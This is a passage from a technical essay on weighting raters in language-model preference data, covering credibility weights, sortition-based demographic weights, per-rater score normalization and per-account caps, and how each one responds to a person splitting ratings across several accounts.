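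Insurers use the same expression to set premiums. As *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains, an insurer charges a customer a weighted average of the rate based on the customer's own record and the average rate for similar customers. After n observations, the customer's record gets a weight of n/(n + K), where K is the typical variance within one customer's record divided by the variance between customers' true expected losses. Insurers estimate K from data or choose it by judgment. A developer can estimate λ in a similar way, but only if several raters judge the same prompts, since otherwise the developer can mistake a difference in taste for a difference in prompts. Community Alignment contains more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten annotators judged.

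The table shows how much the weight matters for the 10 raters with 550 comparisons each and the 90 with 50 each. It gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated support for the short answer when the true average is 50%.

| Spread of raters' own rates (standard deviation) | λ | Pooled | Equal weight | m/(m + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 24 | 1.87 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 2 points | 624 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

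If raters differ a lot, equal weight per rater is almost as good as the best possible weighting, and pooling is much worse. If they hardly differ, pooling is better because it makes full use of the busy raters' data.

The efficient weight still rewards extra accounts. A person who divides m comparisons equally among k accounts gets a total weight of

k × (m/k) / (m/k + λ) = m / (m/k + λ)

This rises with every additional account but always stays below m/λ. One account would have had a weight of m/(m + λ), so splitting can multiply a person's weight by at most

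(m + λ) / λ

When λ = 24, a rater who splits 60 comparisons across several accounts can multiply their weight by at most 3.5. If the hundredth rater uses six accounts with ten comparisons each, they multiply their weight by 2.5 and raise their share from 1% to 2.4%. If they use sixty accounts with one comparison each, they multiply it by 3.4 and raise their share to 3.3%. Under equal weight, those sixty accounts would have a 37.7% share.

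Splitting an account increases a rater's total weight because the derivation assumes that each new account is a new person. A second person's taste is a fresh draw from the population, so it helps cancel out what is unusual about the first person's, while a second account held by the same person repeats the same taste and cancels nothing. If the developer knew that six accounts belonged to one person, the same derivation would treat them as one account of 60 and give them a weight of 60/84. A developer who doesn't know this gives too much weight to one person's taste and underestimates the error in the result.

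A developer can choose a larger λ than the data suggest, which reduces the gain from splitting but also reduces accuracy somewhat. At λ = 600, someone with 60 comparisons can increase their weight by at most 10% by splitting, but someone with 6,000 can still multiply theirs by up to 11. A larger λ also brings the rule closer to pooling, which gives the person with 6,000 comparisons more weight even without splitting.

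### Weights for demographic groups

When every rater has equal weight, a group's influence depends on how many of its members signed up. If a group makes up 5% of the population but only four of 100 raters, it holds 4% of the weight. A developer can correct this by setting the group's total at 5% and dividing it equally among its four raters, who then hold 1.25% each. The other 96 raters share the remaining 95%, or about 0.99% each.

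The calculation is harder with many overlapping groups. Sana and colleagues borrowed a solution from citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people that governments select by lottery to advise on policy. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age so that a panel of 145 raters would resemble US adults. An algorithm called Leximin then builds a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

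They tried two ways of using the lottery. In the first, they draw a single panel and train only on its members' comparisons, with equal weight per member. In the second, they keep all 1,394 raters and weight each by their chance of selection, πᵢ, so a comparison from rater i has weight πᵢ/mᵢ. The two objectives agree on average, because a panel's loss is the mean of its members' Lᵢ and rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, which makes the expected loss (1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ.

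To test the models, Sana and colleagues generated 40 questions for each of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the version trained with selection weights beat the version trained on the pooled loss 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The selection weights both equalized raters and corrected the demographics, so the small improvement could come from either change.

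The model trained on a single panel did better, beating the pooled version 61.8% of the time. That is odd if representativeness is the cause, because the selection weights have the same objective and use ten times as much data. Repetition may explain the result. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the single-panel model trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the pooled model trained on each of its 57,750 twice. The ranking stayed the same when Sana and colleagues trained the single-panel model for fewer steps, but it still trained on each comparison about 12 times. The result could also be due to chance, since they trained on only one panel. Only 56 of that panel's 145 members were in the United States.

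Demographic weights change how much influence a false account has. If someone opens an account and claims to belong to the group of four, the group's 5% is split five ways and the false member gets 1%. The four real members' combined share falls from 5% to 4%, which is what they had before the correction. Four false members would get 2.5% in total, and 16 would get 4%, leaving the real members with 1%.

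The group's fixed share limits the damage to everyone else. Sixteen extra accounts would hold 13.8% of the total weight under equal weighting, but they can never hold more than 5% if they all claim to belong to this group. However, the group's real members lose all the weight that the false accounts gain, and one person can place accounts in several groups. The first false account in a group gets the group's share divided by its new number of accounts, so the best targets are groups with few raters for their size, which are the groups the weights are supposed to help.

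Leximin can make this worse. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, report that volunteers for an assembly can sometimes guarantee their selection by lying about their characteristics. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who guesses which rare combination of traits is needed, and claims to have it, can raise their chance to 100%. In the pool that Sana and colleagues used, the average chance was 145 in 1,394, or 10.4%. An account that raised its chance to 100% would have 0.69% of the training weight, almost ten times the average.

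Other lotteries offer more protection. One called Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible, which is the best defense against lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, Goldilocks, which minimizes

(highest chance / average chance) + γ × (average chance / lowest chance)

where γ sets how much the lowest chance matters. If every combination of traits has many volunteers, a coalition of c liars among n volunteers can raise one member's chance by no more than the order of √c/n. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, choose uniformly among all the panels that meet the quotas, and prove that this resists lying about as well as any method can when the pool is large. Their algorithm could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Both papers study volunteers who misstate their traits, and neither covers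 one volunteer who enters the pool several times.

Another approach estimates each group's preferences first and then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's census share. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) does this to compare language models. It gives each model a baseline score and an adjustment for each demographic group, and uses partial pooling, which keeps the adjustments small unless the groups clearly differ in the data. A few false members would therefore move a small group's estimate less than they would move its plain average, but so would a few real members with unusual views.

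### Limiting what a group can gain

Some researchers try to limit how far a group can push the finished model, whatever its members report. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, sort people into groups by their favorite response. Let wₖ be the share of people whose favorite is response k. A training method has their property of population-bounded manipulability if, however that group misreports its preferences, the model gives response k with a probability of at most

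γ₁ × wₖ + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

Under this condition, a group can make the model always give its favorite response only if the group includes everyone. Standard RLHF without a penalty for departing from the original model fails the condition, because when there are two possible responses, 51% of raters can make the model always give the one they prefer.

The method that Kim and colleagues propose works from the comparisons alone. For each response i, it finds uᵢ, the fraction of people who prefer i to its strongest rival. Anyone whose favorite is i prefers it to every rival, so the group's share wᵢ cannot exceed uᵢ. The trained model then gives response i with probability uᵢ divided by the sum of all the u's. Kim and colleagues prove that a group that misreports its preferences can raise the probability of its favorite to no more than

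uₖ / (uₖ + 1 − wₖ), which is at most (wₖ + 1)/2

The second bound is loose for small groups. For a group of 1%, it is 50.5%. The first bound can be much tighter. With only two responses, uₖ equals wₖ and the first bound equals the group's share.

In the running example, this method makes the model give each answer as often as its share of the raters' weighted choices. With ten accounts under equal weight, the hundredth rater raises the short answer's share to 54.6%, so the model gives that answer 54.6% of the time. Standard training at β = 0.1, run to its optimum, would make the model give it 86% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested manipulation on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. A group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favorite by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under a version of their method. However,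 their most proportional version recommended less popular movies. People preferred its recommendation to a random movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

The guarantee treats the group's size as given. Kim and colleagues say that their condition does not limit what an individual can gain by misreporting. It also does not define who counts as a member of the population. Their method infers the groups' shares without data on who made each comparison. If the developer pools the data, wₖ is the group's share of comparisons, which does not change when raters split the same comparisons among more accounts. If the developer weights accounts equally, wₖ is the group's share of accounts, so false accounts raise both that share and the bound.

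Suppose ten of 100 people favor a response, and 30, including those ten, prefer it to its strongest rival. The group's share is 10%, the looser bound is 55% and the tighter one is 25%. If each of the ten splits their work among ten accounts, the developer sees 190 accounts, 100 of which favor the response. The group's apparent share rises to 53%, the looser bound to 76% and the tighter one to 57%. Kim and colleagues point out that a group cannot make its favorite the model's majority answer by misreporting when wₖ and uₖ are both at most one half, but that guarantee no longer covers these ten people once they have ten accounts each.

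## Per-rater score normalization

Per-rater normalization rescales each account's scores using that account's own average, spread, range or ranks. This changes the judgments themselves, whereas a weight function changes only how much the account counts. Each normalized score therefore depends on the other scores in the same account, and a person with several accounts can choose which scores to group in each one.

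### Why raters' scales differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate responses for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect." The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it, so that raters would not anchor on their earlier numbers. Such a slider gives raters no guidance on whether an adequate answer belongs at 50 or at 80. Kirk and colleagues accept that the scores are harder to compare between people than rankings would be.

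Raters' average scores can differ widely. In *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* (2024), participants' average ratings ranged from 3.12 to 5.55. Training reduces such gaps but doesn't close them. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. The researchers suspect that the translators disagreed about which errors were minor and which were major.

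In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) measured these habits in 361 people from Argentina, Italy and Japan. Each person gave 36 ratings of AI-generated music, scoring qualities such as sweetness and sadness from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated each person's average rating and the share of their ratings at either end of the scale. Ratings differed a good deal between countries, but after the researchers standardized them within each person, they could no longer detect an overall difference. More specific disagreements remained, such as over rough, dissonant excerpts, which mostly struck Italian and Japanese listeners as sour and Argentine listeners as bitter.

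Normalization also removes real differences of opinion. If a rater thinks every response is bad, subtracting their average deletes that view. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) kept raw scores for this reason. Participants rated how likely an event was and had received feedback on how to use the scale, so the researchers treated differences between people's scores as differences in belief.

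### Centering, z-scores, ranges and ranks

Let x be one of an account's scores, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all its scores. The simplest correction is mean-centering:

centered score = x − μ

*Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* centered the scores by subtracting each rater's average, so a positive score meant "better than this person's average." If three raters score the same three responses, one might give 1, 2 and 3, another 3, 4 and 5, and the last 1, 3 and 5. Centering turns the first two sets into −1, 0 and 1, but the last becomes −2, 0 and 2, so that rater still has twice as much effect on the averages. *IKIWISI* (2025), which presents a tool for judging vision-language models by eye, centered each participant's ratings and then rescaled all the ratings together to a range from 0 to 1. Because the rescaling was the same for everyone, people who had spread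 their ratings more widely still counted for more.

A z-score removes the difference in spread as well:

z = (x − μ) / σ

All three raters now have scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores is common in evaluations of language technology. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) did this before averaging ratings of translations, which native speakers of Romansh, a group of Swiss language varieties, gave on a seven-point scale. The choice can affect which system wins. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), averaging raw scores instead of z-scores produced a different ranking of the systems.

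For *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 15,768 ratings of AI answers from more than 70 people. In each of 292 sessions, a participant rated 54 answers that varied in accuracy, speed and delays. The researchers converted the ratings to z-scores, screened out unreliable raters, rescaled the remaining z-scores to run from 1 to 5, and averaged them for each condition. They then trained a model to predict the averages.

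Min-max scaling uses the account's lowest and highest scores:

scaled score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Min-max normalization rescales each account's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this as the first step of Mehestan, a voting algorithm for cases where each person scores only a few of many items. Because those two scores set the scale, a rater who gives one response a 1 and the rest scores between 4 and 5 ends up with nearly every score above 0.75.

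Rank scaling ignores the size of the scores and keeps only their order. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used it to train a reward model for written critiques of edited images. Five trained raters scored each of 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5. The scores did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers replaced each one with its position in that rater's own distribution. If P(x) is the fraction of the rater's scores that are x or lower (the empirical cumulative distribution function, or ECDF), the position is the midpoint of the step at x:

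position = [P(x − 1) + P(x)] / 2

A five has a position of 0.95 if the rater gives fives to 10% of critiques, and 0.70 if the rater gives them to 60%. The researchers averaged the positions across raters and converted the average to a point on the bell curve, so that 0.5 became 0 and 0.84 became about 1. This did slightly better than raw scores or z-scores on their measures of agreement.

### Do z-scores make results more reliable?

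In 2024, Riley and colleagues compared normalization methods for ranking machine translation systems. They had 13 professional translators mark errors in translations from English into German and Chinese, with three translators for each document, and used a formula to turn the errors into scores. This produced nearly 140,000 scores for 28 system outputs, 15 in German and 13 in Chinese.

The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these scores. They measured reliability by stable ranking probability, which is the fraction of ordered pairs of simulated studies with the same design that are stable. A pair is stable if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study points the same way in the second.

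Riley and colleagues compared raw scores with three kinds of normalization. The first multiplied each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters had the same mean. The second did this and then gave more weight to raters who found more errors, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. The third used z-scores, which gave the most stable rankings, but the improvement was often small, and they recommended z-scores only weakly.

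Z-scores improved stability much more when a few raters did most of the rating, or when different raters scored different systems' translations of the same document. Riley and colleagues advise against both designs. Giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled stability for German compared with assigning translations freely, because a harsh rater then affects every system equally. In preference datasets, a few raters often do most of the rating, which is one of the conditions where z-scores helped most in this study.

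*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adopted the z-scores for its own expert ratings. Riley and colleagues note that a stable ranking can still be wrong. Their evidence comes from a small group of professionals, and the study didn't test what happens when one person rates under several accounts.

### Fitting a calibration for each rater

The methods so far use only the rater's scores. A developer who already has a reward model can also compare each rater's scores with the model's. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, assumes that rater j's score for a response is

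score = αⱼ × (reward model's score) + βⱼ + noise

The slope αⱼ is how many points the rater's score rises when the model's rises by one, and the offset βⱼ is the rater's baseline. An ordinary regression on the rater's own scores estimates both. With few scores, the estimates are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one toward the population's average. For the slope,

adjusted slope = ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (population slope), with ω = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ)

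Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and Vⱼ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The offset has a similar formula. Since Vⱼ shrinks as a rater supplies more scores, ω has much the same shape as the efficient weight m/(m + λ). But ω sets how much weight PEBS gives an account's data when estimating that account's slope, not how much the account influences the reward model.

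Raj's estimates for PRISM imply a λ of about 4.8 for the offset. An account with 60 scores therefore keeps 93% of its own estimated offset, and an account with five keeps 51%. A person who splits their work across accounts gets a less personal calibration for each one.

Raj tested PEBS by predicting held-out scores from 1,394 PRISM raters who had each scored at least six responses. The root mean squared error on the 100-point scale was 25.52 when all raters shared one slope and offset. It fell to 23.73 with a separate regression for each rater and to 23.33 with PEBS, 8.58% below the shared version. Most of the gain came from adjusting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slopes alone. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random scores, PEBS reduced the error by 5.88%.

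The model scored the response that a rater preferred higher 68.34% of the time, with or without the method. The formula multiplies scores by a slope and adds a constant, which doesn't change their order when the slope is positive. One rater's adjusted slope was slightly negative, but the measured accuracy was still identical.

PEBS gives extra accounts little to gain. It leaves the reward model untouched and changes only how the developer translates the model's scores into a particular rater's scale. One person's accounts can affect other raters through the population slope, which is an average of the raters' own slopes with weights

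1/Vⱼ = nⱼ × (variance of the model's scores on rater j's responses) / σ²

where nⱼ is the rater's number of scores and σ² is the noise variance. These are called precision weights, and they grow roughly in proportion to the number of ratings, like the pooled loss. If someone splits an account into parts with equally varied responses, the parts' weights add up to the original. If the parts differ in their average model score, the total is lower, because each part's variance leaves out the differences between parts. The estimate of τ² does count accounts equally, so extra accounts can shift how strongly PEBS adjusts everyone.

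This protection ends if the developer trains on the adjusted scores, because an account's calibration then affects the final model. Raj also used these scores to relabel preference pairs and train new models, which raised accuracy on the preferences of new users by 8.8 percentage points for one base model and 12.9 for another.

### One high score among many low ones

A z-score has no fixed upper limit, since it depends on how much the account's other scores vary. Suppose a person wants to promote one response, the target. They give it a high score and give the same low score to the other N − 1 responses in their account. If the high score is d points above the low one, the account's mean is d/N above the low score, so the target is

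d × (N − 1)/N

above the mean. The standard deviation works out as

d × √(N − 1) / N

Dividing the first by the second gives the target's z-score:

z = √(N − 1)

With 60 ratings, the normalized score is 7.7. The gap d cancels out, so a three among 59 twos gets the same normalized score as a five among 59 ones, and a check for extreme raw scores would find nothing unusual about the three.

No other pattern does better. If the target is some distance D above the account's mean, the others must be D below it in total. Their squared deviations add up to at least D²/(N − 1), which happens when they are all equal. The variance is therefore at least

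[D² + D²/(N − 1)] / N = D²/(N − 1)

and the z-score can be at most √(N − 1). (Some software calculates the standard deviation with N − 1 in place of N, which lowers the z-score slightly, from 7.68 to 7.62 for 60 ratings.)

Now let the same person divide N ratings equally among k accounts, and rate the target once from each. Every account has N/k ratings, so the target's z-score in each is √(N/k − 1), and the accounts contribute

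k × √(N/k − 1) = √(kN − k²)

in total. If H honest raters have each scored the target at their own average, their z-scores for it are zero, and the target's mean z-score rises to

√(kN − k²) / (H + k)

With N = 60 and H = 20, one account moves the mean by 0.37, four accounts move it by 0.62, and twelve move it by 0.75. The shift is largest at twelve accounts, or in general at k = NH/(N + 2H). With more accounts than that, each has too few low scores to make its one high score stand out.

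Developers sometimes clip z-scores, so that anything above 3 counts as 3. This reduces the single account's effect from 0.37 to 0.14, because the target's z-score in that account is 7.7. In each of the twelve accounts, the target's z-score is √4 = 2, so clipping leaves their combined effect at 0.75. Splitting therefore multiplies the person's effect by more than five with clipping, compared with two without it. Clipping at 1 would also be harsh on honest raters, and the best split, which would then be thirty accounts, would still move the mean by 0.60.

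The table extends the example to other methods. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the honest raters average 3 with a standard deviation of one point. They all give the target a 3, while the person gives it a 5 and everything else a 1. The first two columns of effects are in points and the others are in standard deviations, but one standard deviation equals one point here.

| Accounts | Ratings per account | Raw scores | Mean-centered | z-scores | z-scores clipped at 3 | Ranks |
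|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra accounts increase a person's influence even with raw scores, because the person can rate the target more than once. Z-scores give a single account almost four times the effect it has with raw scores, but they limit the combined effect of many accounts. Centering nearly doubles the raw effect of one account. The person's low scores pull their average down to almost 1, so their 5 counts as nearly four points above average instead of two. Ranks are the hardest to exploit, because a rating can go no higher than the top of its account's distribution. Min-max scaling, converted to the same units, matches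 raw scores up to thirty accounts. Beyond that, some accounts have only one rating and therefore no range.

The effect of splitting also depends on the number of honest raters. If only five honest raters have rated the target, one account moves its mean z-score by 1.28, and the best split, four accounts, moves it by 1.66. With 200 honest raters, one account moves it by 0.04, and 26 accounts move it by 0.13. Splitting therefore adds proportionally little when an item has few raters, mainly because one account already moves the mean substantially.

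All of this assumes that the person can rate the target from every account. If the platform assigns responses at random from a large pool, most of the accounts will never receive the target. And if only one account rates it, splitting lowers the target's z-score, because that account has fewer low scores.

Screening out unusual accounts can favor splitting for the same reason that clipping does. Guo and colleagues excluded raters whose z-scores went beyond 2 in either direction, and then those whose scores had a rank correlation below 0.5 with the group's average. In the example, the single account fails the z-score test at 7.7, while each of the twelve accounts is exactly at the limit. An account with one high score and 59 equal low ones can't pass the correlation test either, because its correlation is only 0.22 even if the group agrees that the target is the best of the 60. An account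 with five ratings can reach 0.71 if the person scores the target alongside four responses that the group likes less. The *QoNext* study was not vulnerable to this because every session had 54 ratings, but a platform that lets people stop whenever they want would be.

### Accounts with no spread

An account that gives every response the same score has a standard deviation of zero, so computing its z-scores would require dividing by zero. Allouah and colleagues set all of its scores to zero. Spanio and colleagues left one such participant out of their standardized analysis. Chen, Xu and colleagues removed one of their five raters, who gave mostly high scores with almost no variation. Under any of these rules, the account no longer affects which response scores higher.

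A careless split can produce such accounts. Suppose the hundredth rater from the running example scores 30 short answers and 30 long ones, giving every short answer a 5 and every long one a 1. With a single account, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the short answers have z-scores of 1 and the long ones −1. Two accounts with 15 answers of each kind give the same z-scores. But if one account holds the short answers and the other the long ones, the scores within each account are identical, so all 60 z-scores become zero and the person loses all influence.

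Centering has the same weakness, because it removes the differences between accounts' averages. Even an honest rater who happens to see only excellent answers will have half of them marked as below average.

Changing one rating by one point can take an account from no influence to the greatest possible influence. An account that gives 60 threes has no influence, but if it gives 59 threes and one four, the four gets a z-score of 7.7. Some developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect on the account with the four, whose standard deviation is 0.13, unless the constant is of a similar size.

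### Scores and comparisons

These effects don't arise when raters only choose between two responses, because there are no scores to center or rescale. A rater who prefers the short answer in all 60 comparisons keeps their full 1% of the pooled loss, whereas z-scoring removes all influence from a rater who gives 60 responses the same score.

Many datasets start as scores and later become comparisons. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because a developer can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse. Sana and colleagues converted PRISM's ratings to comparisons, always pairing scores from the same rater. Normalizing the scores first would not change which response wins each comparison, because centering, z-scores and min-max scaling all keep the order within an account. The attack with one high score therefore has no effect.

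Normalization matters again if the developer uses the size of the gap between scores, for instance by giving more weight to comparisons with a large gap. In the account with 59 twos and a three, every pair that includes the target has a gap of one point before normalization and 7.8 standard deviations after it. A developer who compares scores from different accounts would face the same problem.

Methods designed for scores can also fail on preference labels. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot sample to predict how much PEBS will reduce the error. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual reduction on four sets of numerical or similar data. On MultiPref, where annotators mark which response they prefer and how strongly, the formula predicted a reduction of 18.0%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. MultiPref's labels have only a few ordered levels, which violates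 the method's assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

According to Allouah and colleagues, Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that the right method can do strictly better with scores than with rankings alone. The result holds even if an adversary distorts each reviewer's scale in any way that keeps the order. It challenges the idea that nothing is lost by replacing scores with comparisons, which some researchers see as the best answer to inconsistent scales because two people who use different numbers may still agree on the order.

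### When each rater scores few items

Normalization has a deeper problem when raters score different items, because each account's mean and spread then depend on which items its owner saw, as with the rater who saw only excellent answers. More ratings per item don't necessarily help. Allouah and colleagues proved that normalizing each rater separately can fail to recover even preferences that everyone shares.

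Sparse unanimity is a minimal standard for voting methods. Suppose all voters agree about how good every item is, but each uses their own scale and scores only some items. Suppose also that any two voters have scored at least two of the same items, and that each voter gave those two items different scores. A voting method is sparsely unanimous if, once each item has enough voters, the result matches the shared preferences up to a change of scale.

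The proof uses a simple case. Item 1 is worth one point, item 2 is worth two, and so on up to item A. Each voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. Min-max scaling turns the scores of a voter who saw item 50 into

item 1: 0, item 2: 1/49 ≈ 0.02, item 50: 1

For a voter who saw item 100, the scores are 0, about 0.01 and 1. Items 50 and 100 both end up with a score of 1, although every voter who knew both would say that item 100 is worth twice as much. Averaging over thousands of voters does not fix this, because every voter who scored item 50 gave it a normalized score of 1. The correlation between the result and the true values is about 0.24 with 100 items and about 0.02 with 10,000.

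The theorem applies to min-max scaling and to any other normalization that uses only one voter's scores at a time, doesn't depend on the voter's choice of scale, treats all items alike and changes only slightly when a score changes slightly. Z-scores qualify, and in the example, they give every third item a score of about 1.41. The theorem also covers many ways of combining the normalized scores, including the mean and the median, as long as each item's result depends only on the scores for that item.

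Allouah and colleagues also simulated 150 voters and 300 items. Half of the voters could not score the best items, and the other half could not score the worst. Taking the median of min-max scores did not recover the voters' shared preferences, even when they scored a large share of the items.

Splitting ratings across accounts makes this problem worse even when the person isn't trying to manipulate anything. Sixty ratings in one account give the developer a fair idea of that person's scale. If the same 60 ratings are spread over twelve accounts, the developer must estimate twelve means and twelve spreads from five ratings each, and will treat differences between the batches as differences between people.

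Every voter in the example scored items 1 and 2, so a developer could fix the problem by stretching each voter's scale until the gap between those two items was the same for everyone. Item 50 would then correctly be 49 gaps above item 1, and item 100 would be 99 gaps above it. But this makes each voter's normalization depend on other voters' scores. Allouah and colleagues warn that a malicious voter could exploit this to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seemed almost indifferent between two items. Mehestan compares voters in this way but limits how far any one account can move the result, a guarantee called Lipschitz resilience. Without such a limit, a person with several accounts could change the scaling of everyone else's scores as well as adding their own.

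## Caps on comparisons per annotator

A cap limits how many comparisons any one account can contribute. Under a cap of c, an account with m comparisons has a weight of

w(m) = min(m, c)

With a cap of c comparisons per annotator, an account's weight grows with the number of comparisons it completes up to c, then stays constant. A cap is a compromise between the pooled loss, which busy raters can dominate, and equal weight per rater, which can count a rater with one comparison as much as a rater with 60.

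### Refusing work, discarding it or slowing it down

A developer can stop accepting work from an account once it reaches the cap. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign* when they asked people whether AI agents' messages leaked private information. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and allowed each one a single submission of six samples, each comparing two responses. The dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 annotators, so no account supplied more than about 0.17% of it.

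Tamber and colleagues imposed the limit to get a diverse set of annotators. They had also shortened the assignments after small pilot studies. Other developers might want a cap because raters judge less carefully when they are tired, or to limit the harm that one careless or hostile account can do.

A developer can also accept and pay for all the work but cap how much of it enters training. One way is to draw c comparisons at random from each account that has more. Another is to keep all m of the account's comparisons and multiply the loss on each by c/m. The two methods have the same objective on average, but the second uses all the data. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, applies a similar cap to prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site keeps only a limited number of samples for each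 of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

A rate limit restricts how much an account can do in a given period. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) mentions a daily limit on votes from each IP address, which identifies an internet connection. IP addresses correspond only roughly to people, since everyone in an office may share one and someone with a phone and a home connection may have two.

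If an account can make at most r comparisons a day and the developer collects data for T days, the rate limit caps each account at r × T comparisons. At ten comparisons a day, someone who wants to make 240 needs 24 days with one account or six days with four. If the developer collects data for at least 24 days, the extra accounts save this person time but don't increase their final influence.

### What extra accounts gain

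If the cap is c comparisons, an account below it has the same weight as under the pooled loss, so its owner gains nothing by splitting it. A person who makes m comparisons, where m is greater than c, needs m/c accounts, rounded up, for every comparison to count.

Suppose the hundredth rater in the running example makes 240 comparisons, the other 99 make 60 each, and the cap is 60. The table assumes that the hundredth rater divides the work equally among their accounts.

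| Accounts | Comparisons that count | Share of the weight | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 120 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 180 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 240 | 3.9% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 240 | 3.9% | 0.08 |

Adding accounts beyond the fourth makes no difference. Under equal weight, ten accounts would have given this person 9.2%. An uneven split can lose some of the gain. Two accounts with 200 and 40 comparisons have a combined weight of 100, while two accounts with 120 each have a combined weight of 120.

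The pooled loss would also give this person 3.9%, so using four accounts only cancels the cap. The result is worse if the cap restricts other people too. Suppose all 100 people make 240 comparisons each. The pooled loss gives each of them 1%, however many accounts they use. A cap of 60 per account also gives each of them 1% if everyone keeps to one account, but if one person uses four, that person gets 3.9% and everyone else gets slightly less than 1%.

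An annotator who evades a cap by using extra accounts also hides how much of the data comes from one person. With no cap, the developer would have seen one account with 240 comparisons and could have checked whether its owner had unusual tastes.

### The price of an extra comparison

If an account costs a, and each new account lets c more comparisons count, then the price of each extra comparison is

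a / c

Someone who buys an extra account pays for it on top of the effort of making the comparisons, and a lower cap spreads that price over fewer comparisons. At the $70 that AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid a seller, the price per comparison is $0.12 under a cap of 600, $1.17 under a cap of 60 and $7 under a cap of 10.

These prices make tight caps look better than they are, because a tight cap also reduces the weight of honest raters. A person who wants a share s of the total needs enough accounts to outweigh a given fraction of everyone else's capped work. If the other accounts have mᵢ comparisons each, the number needed is

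s / (1 − s) × Σ min(mᵢ/c, 1)

rounded up. The sum counts every account that has reached the cap as one and every other account as a fraction. It grows as the cap tightens, but it can never exceed the number of honest accounts.

The next table applies this to the earlier example of ten raters with 550 comparisons each and 90 raters with 50 each. It shows what a newcomer would need to get 5% of the weight. The standard error, in percentage points, is for the honest raters' estimated support for the short answer. It assumes that raters' own rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the developer discards everything above the cap.

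| Cap | Honest comparisons kept | Standard error | Accounts needed for 5% | Comparisons needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.87 | 1 | 527 |
| 200 | 6,500 | 1.36 | 2 | 343 |
| 100 | 5,500 | 1.23 | 3 | 290 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.22 | 6 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.84 | 6 | 53 |

Lowering the cap to 50 makes the estimate more accurate and forces the newcomer to find more accounts. Lowering it further to 10 helps only the newcomer, who still needs six accounts but does only a fifth of the work. The estimate becomes almost as poor as with no cap. In this example, the best cap is close to the number of comparisons an ordinary rater makes.

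The developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping all the comparisons and reducing their weight. The standard error would then be 1.20 under a cap of either 50 or 10. But the newcomer would still need only 53 comparisons under the cap of 10.

How much honest work a cap discards depends on how the developer collected the data. In Community Alignment, a cap of 67 comparisons, the median per annotator, would discard 87% to 93% of the busiest annotator's work. That person would need eight to 15 accounts to make all of it count. The same cap would have discarded a far larger share of Anthropic's 2022 data, keeping at most 7,705 of the 169,352 comparisons (less than 5%) from its 115 annotators. A developer who relies on a few experienced raters can't use a tight cap without recruiting many more people.

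### Caps on paid work

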